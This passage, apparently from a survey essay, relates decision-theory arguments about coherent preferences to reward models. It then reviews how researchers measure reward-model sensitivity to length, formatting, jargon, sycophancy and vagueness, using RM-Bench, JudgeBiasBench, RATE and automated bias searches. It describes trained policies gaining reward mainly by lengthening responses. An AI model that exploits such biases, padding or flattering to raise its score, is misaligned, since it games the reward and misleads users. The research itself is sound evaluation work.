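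One argument for the coarse description uses a money pump. A trader deals in trips and can't sell "home without cowardice" as a separate item. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip, pays to exchange it for Rome, then pays again to stay at home. The trader offers mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with. He lost money even though his finely described preferences were transitive throughout. Broome replies that the trader cheated by making the option Maurice held worse, like a thief who steals a shirt and sells it back to its owner. Filipović answers that the trader used no hidden information, and that if transitivity is supposed to protect people from exploitation, it should protect them from this.

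### Same option, different description

Home with cowardice differs from home without it in at least one real respect, but psychologists have also studied cases in which two descriptions refer to exactly the same option. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) treat the invariance criterion as part of rational choice. Under this criterion, preferences should not change when only the description does.

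The best-known test of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Respondents were told that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most chose the first programme. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Most chose the gamble. If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so both groups had the same two options.

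The result shows that the wording changed what most people chose. It doesn't show that any one respondent held contradictory preferences, because different people read the two versions. Mamou adds that even the change in what most people chose counts as inconsistency only if "saved" and "not dying" mean the same to the respondents and they care only about the number of deaths. That is plausible here, but it is a judgement about the options that doesn't come from the axioms.

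Invariance is the rule that a choice should not depend on how the same options are described. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that people follow this rule when it obviously applies but often violate it otherwise. They consider it essential to a theory of how people should choose, but false as a description of actual choices.

José Luis Bermúdez disagrees with the first half of that, and argues in *Against extensionality* (2022) that some framing effects are rational. His typical case is a person who prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same thing under different descriptions. In one example, George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier first as a fascist, whom he had come to Spain to shoot, and then as a fellow human being, whom he could not shoot. Both descriptions were true, and each brought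 out a reason that the other left out. On this view, someone who shifts between them may be responding to the reasons on both sides.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their account, Orwell disliked one aspect of shooting and liked another, and he had to weigh them, as people do in most hard decisions. This requires no exception to invariance. Their reply seems right for a case like Orwell's, in which both reasons are present whichever word comes to mind. Neither side's argument would justify the respondents' choices in the disease experiment, because "400 will die" doesn't give a reason that "200 will be saved" leaves out.

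Chatbot responses are hard to place in this debate because the user receives the wording itself. In the disease problem, the outcome is a number of survivors, and the wording isn't part of it. Two chatbot responses with the same content can differ in ways that matter to a reader, such as reading time, and invariance alone doesn't determine which of those differences a score may reflect.

### Six texts and three contents

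Suppose a reward model scores answers to one question. An answer can have one of three contents, A, B or C, with quality 3, 2 and 1. Each content comes in a short version and a long version that makes the same points in more words. The reward model adds 3 to the score of each long version.

| Content | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| A (quality 3) | 3 | 6 |
| B (quality 2) | 2 | 5 |
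| C (quality 1) | 1 | 4 |

The six texts have six different scores, so the ranking is complete and transitive. From top to bottom, it runs long A, long B, long C, short A, short B, short C. Now consider three of the comparisons:

- Long A (6) beats short B (2).
- Long B (5) beats short C (1).
- Long C (4) beats short A (3).

Someone who looks only at the contents sees A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

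Maurice's preferences form a circle that disappears when his options are described more finely, whereas the reward model already works with the finest possible description, the full text, and a circle appears only when an observer groups the texts by content. The two cases also involve different kinds of properties. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, separate properties that belong to an option itself from relational properties, which an option has only in a particular context. Cowardice is relational because it depends on what Maurice turned down, but a text has the same length whatever it competes with. The dispute about the reward model is therefore only about whether length justifies a preference.

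The circle depends on comparing texts of different lengths, with A long in one comparison and short in another. If all the texts are long, or all are short, A beats B and B beats C, as they should. A defender of the reward model could therefore call the circle a trick, but mixed comparisons are common in practice. In best-of-N selection, a language model's N responses usually differ in both content and length. Circles can also be avoided with a stricter definition, in which one content beats another only if its lowest-scoring version outscores the other's highest-scoring version. This relation is always transitive, but in the example no content beats any other, because the best version of each scores at least 4 and the worst scores at most 3.

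Averaging can also give each content a single score. Mamou discusses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of a broad option is the average value of the specific ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. A content that is long with probability p would then score its quality plus 3p. These scores always rank contents transitively, but the ranking depends on how often the writer uses the long version of each. If A is long 10% of the time and C is long 90% of the time, A averages 3.3 and C averages 3.7, so C ranks higher although it is the worst of the three.

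### How small the style bonus has to be

The reversals disappear if the bonus is small enough. Write each score as q + s, where q is the quality of the content and s is the bonus for style, which lies between 0 and some maximum b. Suppose content X is better than content Y by a gap g. A text with content Y outscores a text with content X when

s(Y) − s(X) > g

The left side is at most b, which it reaches when Y gets the whole bonus and X gets none. So if b is smaller than g, no version of Y can match or beat any version of X. For this to hold for every pair of contents, the largest style bonus must be smaller than the smallest quality gap. If some styles lower the score, b is the difference in score between the most and least favoured styles.

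In the example the smallest gap is 1 and the bonus is 3, so the condition fails. With a bonus of 0.5, it holds, and every version of A outscores every version of B. A bonus of 1.5 is too large. Short A (3) beats long C (2.5), long C beats short B (2), and long B (3.5) beats short A, so the choices form another circle.

Real responses rarely satisfy the condition because many are almost equally good. For instance, the false answer about autumn leaves beat the true one so narrowly that a very small style bonus could have decided the result. As the gaps approach zero, any bonus will reverse the ranking of some pairs.

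Many of these reversals do little harm. If the reward model picks the highest-scoring of several texts, that text's content can be worse than the best available by at most b, because a larger gap would have outweighed the bonus. A bonus of 0.1 on this scale can only swap contents of nearly equal quality, while a bonus of 3 can replace the best content with the worst.

### Trading with the scorer

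A trader can't run a money pump on these scores. Suppose a program owns one text and accepts any trade in which the new text scores higher by more than the fee, with fees in the same units as the scores. The program starts with short A, and the fee is 0.5 per trade.

| Trade | Score of the text held | Fees paid so far | Quality of the content held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with short A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
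| Short A for long C | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Long C for long B | 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Long B for long A | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |

The program has gone from A to C to B and back to A. To repeat the cycle, the trader would have to return it to short A, but the program refuses that trade even without a fee, because its score would fall from 6 to 3. By its own scores, the program is better off, since it started with 3 and now has 6 minus 1.5 in fees, or 4.5.

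To someone who values only content, the program has lost 1.5, because it paid that much and ended with the same content, worth 3, that it started with. The trader could also have sold the program long A directly for any fee below 3. If the trading had stopped after one step, the program would have paid 0.5 to exchange the best content for the worst.

The loss is limited here because there are only two lengths. If every extra hundred words added another point, the trader could keep selling longer versions of A. The trader would never sell the same text twice, so this isn't a money pump in the usual sense, but the losses would grow in the same way.

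Choices go in a true circle only if something outside the scorer undoes the change in style. For example, a publishing system might use one program to replace each draft with the highest-scoring alternative and another to cut drafts down to a word limit. The first turns short A into long A, the second turns it back, and each round uses computation. The second program corresponds to the thief in Broome's comparison, since it removes the length that the first has just added. Maurice is easier to lead in a circle, because merely offering him mountaineering makes his evening at home worse, while a new competitor leaves a text's score unchanged.

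### Three senses of coherence

The word "coherent" covers at least three different claims about a scorer.

A scorer is transitive over texts if its ranking of them contains no circle, which any fixed score guarantees.

A scorer is consistent over contents if changes of style alone never reverse its ranking of two contents. Giving each response a score does not guarantee this, and checking it requires first deciding which texts share a content and which differences are only style. The requirement of indifference applies here. A reward model should give two versions of an answer the same score if they differ in no way that justifies a preference. Equal scores for such versions are sufficient for consistency over contents but not necessary, because a style bonus smaller than every quality gap violates the requirement without reversing any ranking.

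A scorer is answerable to an outside standard if something other than its own scores determines whether its ranking is right, even if the ranking turns out to be wrong. The standard might be whether the claims in a response are true, or whether the user could do what they wanted after reading it.

These properties come apart, as three scorers for the texts above show. The standard in the last column is the quality of the content.

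| Scorer | Transitive over texts | Consistent over contents | Ranks contents by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality plus 3 for length | Yes | No | No |
| C gets 3, B gets 2, A gets 1, at any length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quality only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scorer in the middle row ignores style completely but still gives the highest score to the worst content. A test that varied only length would not detect this.

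Consistency over contents requires some outside judgement, as Sen's argument implies, but not a full standard of quality. Two readers who disagree about what makes a poem good may still agree that the triple spacing described in a later section doesn't improve an answer to a factual question. That agreement is enough to test a reward model for one kind of inconsistency, even though it doesn't settle which poem should win.

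### When style is part of what people value

The worked example assumed that length was worth nothing. Someone could reject that assumption and say that the reward model rewards both content and fullness, and trades one against the other. Weisel and Zultan's reply to Bermúdez supports this reading. On their account, preferences that look circular can be ordinary trade-offs between aspects, and it isn't irrational to accept somewhat weaker content for a fuller explanation. The six scores don't rule this out, because they fit "quality of 3, 2 and 1 plus a bias of 3 toward length" exactly as well as "a long answer is better by 3".

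The objection is clearly right for some responses. Most of a condolence letter's value lies in its tone, so a scorer that gave a cold letter the same score as a warm one would be a bad one. A numbered list can help someone who is following instructions with their hands full. The requirement of indifference allows preferences like these, because it applies only when no difference between the responses justifies a preference.

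But people who claim that a style has value usually give a reason, and researchers can check whether a reward model's scores fit that reason. If long answers are better because they explain more, padding shouldn't raise the score. If bold text is better because it helps readers find their place, it should raise the score of a two-page answer and make little difference to a one-line answer. If a reward model adds the same bonus in every case, its scores don't fit the reason given. In the worked example, the long versions only repeat the short ones, so better explanation can't account for the extra 3 points.

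The size of the bonus matters too. Suppose readers value the long version by 0.5 more, so that long C is worth 1.5 to them and short A is worth 3. The reward model scores them 4 and 3, so it still ranks them in the wrong order. Of its bonus of 3, 0.5 reflects something readers want and 2.5 does not. Under the earlier condition, the 2.5 would have to be smaller than the smallest gap in what the texts are worth to readers, including the value of length. That gap is 0.5 here, for example between short A and long A. A length bonus can't reverse that pair, because readers also prefer the longer text. The pairs at risk are those in which the shorter text is worth more, such as short A and long B. Their gap is also 0.5, and the reward model reverses it.

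The emptiness problem returns if anything a reward model rewards automatically counts as part of what it values. Every score would then be right by definition, including those of a scorer that counts words, and no test could find a bias.

Such tolerance has some merit when applied to people. It seems overbearing to tell Maurice which of his feelings may affect his holidays, and Dreier rejected Broome's solution partly because it constrains people too much. But developers build a reward model to stand in for other people's judgement, so they lose nothing by declaring that some differences must not affect its scores. They can't identify those differences from the training labels alone, because a label records which response won but not why. An annotator may have picked a longer response because it explained more, or because it looked thorough at a glance.

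The list also can't be the same for every prompt. Extra length doesn't improve an answer to "What is the capital of France?", but a student who asks for a worked solution wants the steps, and a user who asks for two sentences wants a short response. In that last case, the length of the response matters relative to what the user asked for, which makes it a relational property in Dietrich and List's sense. A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it could in principle learn to score that relation instead of the word count. Filipović's point that the rules for telling options apart depend on context also applies here, so anyone who claims a reward model is biased has to specify for which prompts and which readers the attribute should make no difference.

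## How sensitivity to an attribute is measured

The quickest way to check whether a reward model favours long responses is to score a large collection of responses and see whether the longer ones score higher. But the same scores can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether one compares responses across prompts or only within each prompt.

### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

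Suppose a reward model scores three responses to a factual question and three to a request for an essay.

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Essay request | 110, 120, 130 | 8, 7, 6 |

Within each prompt, every ten extra words lower the score by 1, so the correlation between length and score is −1. If we pool all six responses, the correlation is about +0.89, because the essays are longer than the factual answers and also score higher.

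The pooled correlation also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. If we subtract 5 from the three essay scores, it drops to −0.16, and if we subtract 10, it drops to −0.99. The correlation within each prompt stays at −1.

Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one. Fein and colleagues note that earlier corrections for length bias typically target a pooled figure and so may not carry over to best-of-N selection.

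*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines a within-prompt measure for attributes that a response either has or lacks. For each prompt, the measure takes the average score of responses with the attribute minus the average score of those without it, then averages these differences over all prompts. The paper doesn't use this measure because a language model may almost never produce the attribute unless told to. For example, the study included triple spacing between words as an attribute, but none of the sampled responses had it.

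Comparing responses within a prompt leaves another problem, because responses of different lengths usually differ in other ways too. If the longer answers to a question are more often correct, a reward model that scored only correctness would still give them higher scores on average. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *RATE* using a sentiment classifier, which rates how positive a film review is and should ignore length. They assembled sets of reviews in which the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The gap between the classifier's average ratings of long and short reviews grew from set to set, even though the classifier stayed the same.

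### Counterfactual pairs

To separate length from everything that comes with it, researchers compare two versions of the same response that differ, as nearly as possible, in one attribute only. The usual measure for such counterfactual pairs is the average score difference, which Wang and colleagues call bias strength:

bias strength = average of [r(x, version with the attribute) − r(x, version without it)]

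Both versions answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Statisticians call this quantity an average treatment effect, the same term they use for a drug's effect in a clinical trial.

Bias strength is an average, so it can hide how an attribute affects individual responses. If an attribute raises the score by 0.1 in nine pairs and lowers it by 2 in the tenth, its bias strength is −0.11, even though the version with the attribute wins nine of the ten comparisons. An attribute that adds 2 points to half of the responses and takes 2 points from the other half has a bias strength of zero. The mix of prompts also matters, because averaging can hide a bias that appears on only some kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues found that one reward model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad range of prompts, so they measure bias one topic at a time.

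Adding an attribute to responses that lack it may also have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. For instance, bold text might raise the score of a long technical answer, where writers tend to use it, and do nothing for a short chatty one. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects both separately and together, and report that they can differ substantially. Because reward models use different ranges of scores, the researchers divide each effect by the spread of the scores before comparing models.

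Researchers need thousands of pairs, so they usually have a language model write them. The instruction given to that model then defines the attribute being measured. "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" produce different rewrites, and a reward model might respond to one and not the other. Even when precisely instructed to change one thing, the language model tends to change others.

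### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter, and it almost always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever it is told to change. To build a test around this, they chose an attribute that should not affect a film review's score, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel.

One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites shows no effect from the first letter, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

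The RATE procedure does this for every response:

1. If the original has the attribute, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back. If the original lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then takes it out.
2. The effect is the score of the rewritten version with the attribute minus the score of the rewritten version without it. The original's score isn't used.

As Reber and colleagues put typos into more of the words, the estimates from the plain comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimates from the double rewrite stayed close to zero. The original response can still be used to check the rewriter, because a response rewritten twice would score about the same as the original if the rewriter changed only the attribute. When GPT-4o rewrote a set of chat responses twice for sentiment, the scores visibly shifted.

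Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, it must be as likely to fix typos when adding the attribute as when removing it. Second, the unwanted changes must change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present.

Spelling probably satisfies the first assumption, but length may not. A rewriter can easily add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. The unwanted change then depends on the direction of the rewrite, so a second rewrite doesn't cancel it. Reber and colleagues have no perfect rewrites to compare against, so they read samples and judge whether they look right.

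For the leading reward models of 2024, the plain comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from the way people measured it.

### Tests that set style against quality

A measured effect of style may be too small to change which response gets the higher score. Some benchmarks test whether it does by pairing a good response in a plain style with a worse one in a style that reward models tend to score highly.

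Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected a correct and an incorrect response to each of about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them, so that a reward model couldn't find the better response by recognizing the stronger writer. Each response comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. Three correct versions and three incorrect ones make nine comparisons per prompt:

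- In three easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- In three normal comparisons, both have the same style.
- In three hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

The reward model with the best overall result at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the correct response in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Guessing would give 50%. The "quality plus 3 for length" scorer in the previous section would get 100%, 100% and 0%.

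A model can have high hard accuracy because it is biased toward plain responses. A scorer that always picked the plainest response would get every hard comparison right and every easy one wrong, without assessing correctness. One of the 20 best models leaned this way, with 57.5% accuracy on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better sign of sensitivity to style than hard accuracy alone, and its direction shows which style the model favours.

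The short versions are also summaries that leave out most of what the long ones say. In the general-knowledge part, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the long ones average 351. A reward model that picks a long answer with one mistake over a short correct one may therefore be responding to the extra true information as well as to length.

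Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, try to separate bias from lack of knowledge. They count a scorer's mistake as bias only if it appears when an irrelevant attribute changes. A scorer that prefers "the square root of 36 is 7" to the right answer when both are written in the same style makes a knowledge error. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 types of bias, including length, confident tone, flattery, invented citations and the order of the responses.

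For attributes of style, they start from pairs that people have already ranked. A language model rewrites both responses, weakening the attribute in the better one and adding it to the worse one. The measure, called the bias sensitivity rate, is:

(pairs ranked correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it) / (pairs ranked correctly before the rewrite)

Bias sensitivity rates ranged from 11.4% to 26.6% for seven reward models and from 10.2% to 42.4% for 11 LLM judges. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted these rates poorly. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 ranked 83.0% and 83.1% of those pairs correctly, but their rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

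The rate counts only changes from right to wrong, so it also includes instability that has nothing to do with bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs, which gives its rate of 10.2%, but from wrong to right on 291, for a net loss of 93 pairs out of 4,504. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, which is much stronger evidence that the added attributes biased its choices.

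A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten responses, and Zhou and colleagues dropped every pair on which it no longer agreed with the human ranking. This left 291 of the 500 pairs for length. The filter removes rewrites that damaged the better response, but it may also remove pairs in which the attribute misled Gemini, which would have been the hardest cases in the test.

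One way to avoid rewriting responses is to look for conflicts between style and quality in real votes. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set, Arena-StyleConflict, from 1,000 pairs in a public record of votes on chatbot responses. In each pair, the voter preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five recent reward models on this set and on the two earlier benchmarks.

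| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBiasBench, style | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 73.9 | 22.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 70.1 | 36.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 57.8 | 50.7 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 70.1 | 34.1 |
| Average | 52.5 | 67.0 | 32.8 |

Which model is least biased depends on the benchmark. The Skywork model does best on the first two and second worst on the third. InternLM2 does best on the third and worst on JudgeBiasBench. A single benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that one reward model is less sensitive to style than another.

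The low scores on Arena-StyleConflict partly reflect how the set was chosen. Suppose voters pick the longer response in 60% of otherwise similar pairs. The best prediction for any such pair is then that the longer response wins, but this is wrong for every pair in the set, which contains only votes for the shorter one. Without a matching set of votes for the longer response, we can't tell how much of the 67% error rate comes from bias and how much from this selection.

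### Searching for unknown biases

All these methods need a list of attributes to test, and nobody would think to put triple spacing on the list. Wang and colleagues automated the search for candidates. They ran it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time:

1. The researchers choose a topic, such as requests for medical advice, and a language model writes many user prompts about it. Six open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
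2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and suggests features that might explain the differences. Its instructions don't mention reward models, so that it won't simply list well-known biases. The researchers also reverse the scores, so that the best-scoring answers appear to be the worst. This steers the suggestions toward features that people would dislike.
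3. After merging similar suggestions, the program keeps 64. For each one, a rewriter adds the feature to a sample of answers. The program records the average change in score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether each answer was better with the feature or without it.
4. The program drops the features that raise the score least and those that the judge likes most. From the rest, it favours features that no other candidate beats on both counts.
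5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the program tests those too. It runs five rounds of testing in all.
6. The survivors face new prompts and three rewriters from different companies. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people wouldn't actually object to.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of the 17 met both conditions at the required significance level on a final set of prompts that the search had not used.

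The repeated rounds let the search reach features absent from the original answers. A typo in one answer led to the suggestion "spelling errors". Spelling errors lowered the score, as did the next variation, repeated words, but the one after that, extra spaces between words, raised it. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds of variations found more than a single large batch did, although Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

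To see what the search might miss, they planted known biases in a reward model and checked whether step 2 suggested them. It often did, even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the planted effect. It did best when the sampled answers were fairly evenly split between having and lacking the feature, and did poorly on features that were nearly always or nearly never present. The whole search could therefore miss a rare bias if no similar feature appeared in the sampled answers.

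To save money, Wang and colleagues' search also uses only one rewrite per comparison. It compares each original answer with a version that has the feature added, so it doesn't cancel the rewriter's other changes as RATE does. They told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, and used three rewriters in the hope that their unwanted changes would differ. When two rewriters added the same feature to the same answer, the resulting score changes correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53. The score change in any one pair therefore depended a good deal on which model did the rewriting, and only the average over many pairs and several rewriters is a useful measure of the feature's effect.

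### Choosing a standard

None of these measurements shows by itself that a reward model has made a mistake. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and a reward model scores a padded answer 1 point higher than a short one that makes the same correct points. Whether this is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge the answers.

By the standard of correctness, it isn't, since both answers are right. Fein and colleagues use this standard in their tests on mathematics problems. They don't require a reward model to ignore length. They require it to pick a correct solution over an incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or long. For expressions of doubt, the same standard gives a full ranking:

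correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect and direct

Hedging should thus lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking only makes sense for a reward model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It also can't be applied to tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a condolence letter.

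If the standard is what most people prefer, the extra point for padding is an error only if a majority would pick the short answer. This standard works for letters and poems as well as for facts, but people have biases too. If most readers are impressed by length, a reward model with the same bias will match their preferences, and the test won't detect the bias.

An LLM judge is a cheap substitute for a human majority. Wang and colleagues argue that their choice of judge matters little, because readers can see from the examples that the features are undesirable. This is convincing for triple spacing but less so for subtler features. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three LLM judges, including an earlier Claude model, picked the more flattering of two responses roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. A search that used one of those judges as its standard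 would tend to miss a reward model's preference for flattery.

Under the requirement of indifference, the extra point is an error because padding gives no reason to prefer either answer, and a 1-point penalty for padding would be just as wrong. Two texts almost never get exactly the same score, so a test of indifference needs some tolerance. One option is to compare the effect of style with the effect of content in the same reward model. Liu and colleagues give an example with three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct explanation scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, lowered the score by 0.01. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19. The remark isn't pure padding, but it changed the score 19 times as much as getting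 the central fact wrong did, which is too much under any reasonable tolerance.

### Five attributes compared with human votes

The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues combines counterfactual pairs with the standard of the human majority. It covers five attributes:

- Length: the response uses more words to make the same points.
- Structure: it presents its points as a list.
- Jargon: it uses technical terms where plain words would do.
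- Sycophancy: it agrees with the user and echoes their wording.
- Vagueness: it touches on many aspects in general terms and explains none of them.

The tests for length, structure and jargon used 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy test used 100 generated questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language processing, because a vague answer to a scientific question is clearly a poor one. GPT-4o answered all the questions and rewrote each answer twice, following RATE. Four reward models and three LLM judges then ranked the pairs, and three people voted on each of the 100 pairs per attribute.

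Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions. The ideal skew matches the human figure, which need not be 50%, since people may have good reasons to like an attribute.

Neither measure can replace the other. Suppose a model picks the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs and people pick it in 34. They disagree on 26 pairs if the 34 are all among the 60, but on 94 if none are. Even if the model and people had equal skews, they could still disagree by picking the longer version in different pairs.

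Averaged over the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The attributes differed widely:

- Structure caused the least trouble. The reward models picked the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people picked it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 13%.
- For length, the reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%.
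- For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, with disagreement on more than half of the pairs. Two raters who chose independently at those rates would disagree on about 49%, so the reward models' choices about jargon had no useful relation to people's.
- For vagueness, the reward models picked the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs and again disagreed with people on more than half.
- For sycophancy, they picked the flattering version slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

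The human votes are uncertain. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among the three voters as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, close to the 75% expected from three people flipping coins. People leaned toward the shorter version overall, but the majority in any one pair could easily have gone the other way with three different voters. Some of the model's disagreement with the human majority on these two attributes must therefore be noise in the votes, so for length, the gap between the model's skew and the human skew is the more reliable result.

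Voters agreed most about vagueness, at 85.7%. Those three voters wrote the study. They had the expertise to judge answers about language research but also knew what they were testing for. The vagueness pairs also differ in content, because GPT-4o had to make the specific version by picking one aspect and explaining it in depth at about the same length. Preferring the vague version may mean preferring broad coverage to depth, which is a poor choice for these questions but not purely a matter of style.

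Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each attribute predicts preferences. They correlated the difference in the attribute between the two versions, such as the difference in word count, with which version was chosen. The average correlation over the five attributes was −0.12 for human choices, a slight tendency against the attributes, and +0.36 for the reward models' choices, a moderate tendency toward them.

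### Tracing the preferences to training data

All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of the biases. They labelled 2,500 pairs of responses for the five attributes and examined those in which only one response had the attribute. When only one response was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Training on these preferences therefore encourages a reward model to give some credit for lists and jargon.

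The training labels explain the other attributes less well. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, each attribute's correlation with the labels was close to its correlation with people's votes on the rewritten pairs, so the labels give no obvious reason for the reward models to favour length and vagueness more than people do. The labelling was also fairly crude, and attributes that often occur together in the training data, such as length and lists, are hard to tell apart by counting.

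Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. Some of that apparent strengthening comes from how skew is calculated. If lists win 65.5% of otherwise even comparisons, the data support a bonus of about 0.64 points for a list under the Bradley-Terry model, because σ(0.64) is about 0.655. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would match the data, yet it would prefer the list in every pair where nothing else differed. Its skew would be 100%, because skew measures how often one version scores higher, not by how much. For jargon, the data would support a bonus of only 0.18 points, but the skew would also be 100%. Skew alone therefore can't show whether a reward model has exaggerated a pattern in its training data. Showing that would require comparing the average score difference with the bonus that the data support.

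## Length

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's public preference data and used it to score 4,000 chatbot responses. The scores rose with length. They suspected that annotators tend to prefer longer text, so the labels would reflect length as well as quality.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained language models with reinforcement learning in three settings: general questions, technical questions and conversations. Responses grew longer in all three, and the average on general questions rose from 100 tokens to 230. They then grouped responses of similar length and measured how much scores had risen within each group. On general questions, these within-group gains made up 2% of the total gain in score, and the rest came from writing longer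 responses. Within-group gains made up 27% of the total for conversations and 53% for technical questions, where responses had little room to grow because they started close to the length limit.

Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A response of the target length gets a reward of 1, and the reward falls as the response gets longer or shorter. LLM judges compared the trained models with the same models before reinforcement learning. The table gives the trained models' win rates and the win rates for taking the longest of eight responses from the original model.

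| Setting | Trained on a reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone reproduced nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. On general questions, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something else that the judges liked. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on general questions and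 51% on conversations.

### Newer models that penalize length

Since then, some developers have curated their preference data to remove the advantage of long responses. Fein and colleagues examined the results in five reward models. The oldest, which they call DeBERTa after the language model it is built on, dates from 2023. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which uses one training procedure on different base models, and the fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The four newer models all score at or near the top of RewardBench 2.

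For each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the researchers prepared three solutions:

- a concise correct one, averaging 171 words
- an incorrect one, averaging 184 words
- a verbose correct one, averaging 477 words

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all three solutions. It produced the verbose solution by rewriting the concise one with more explanation and the same final answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

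| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
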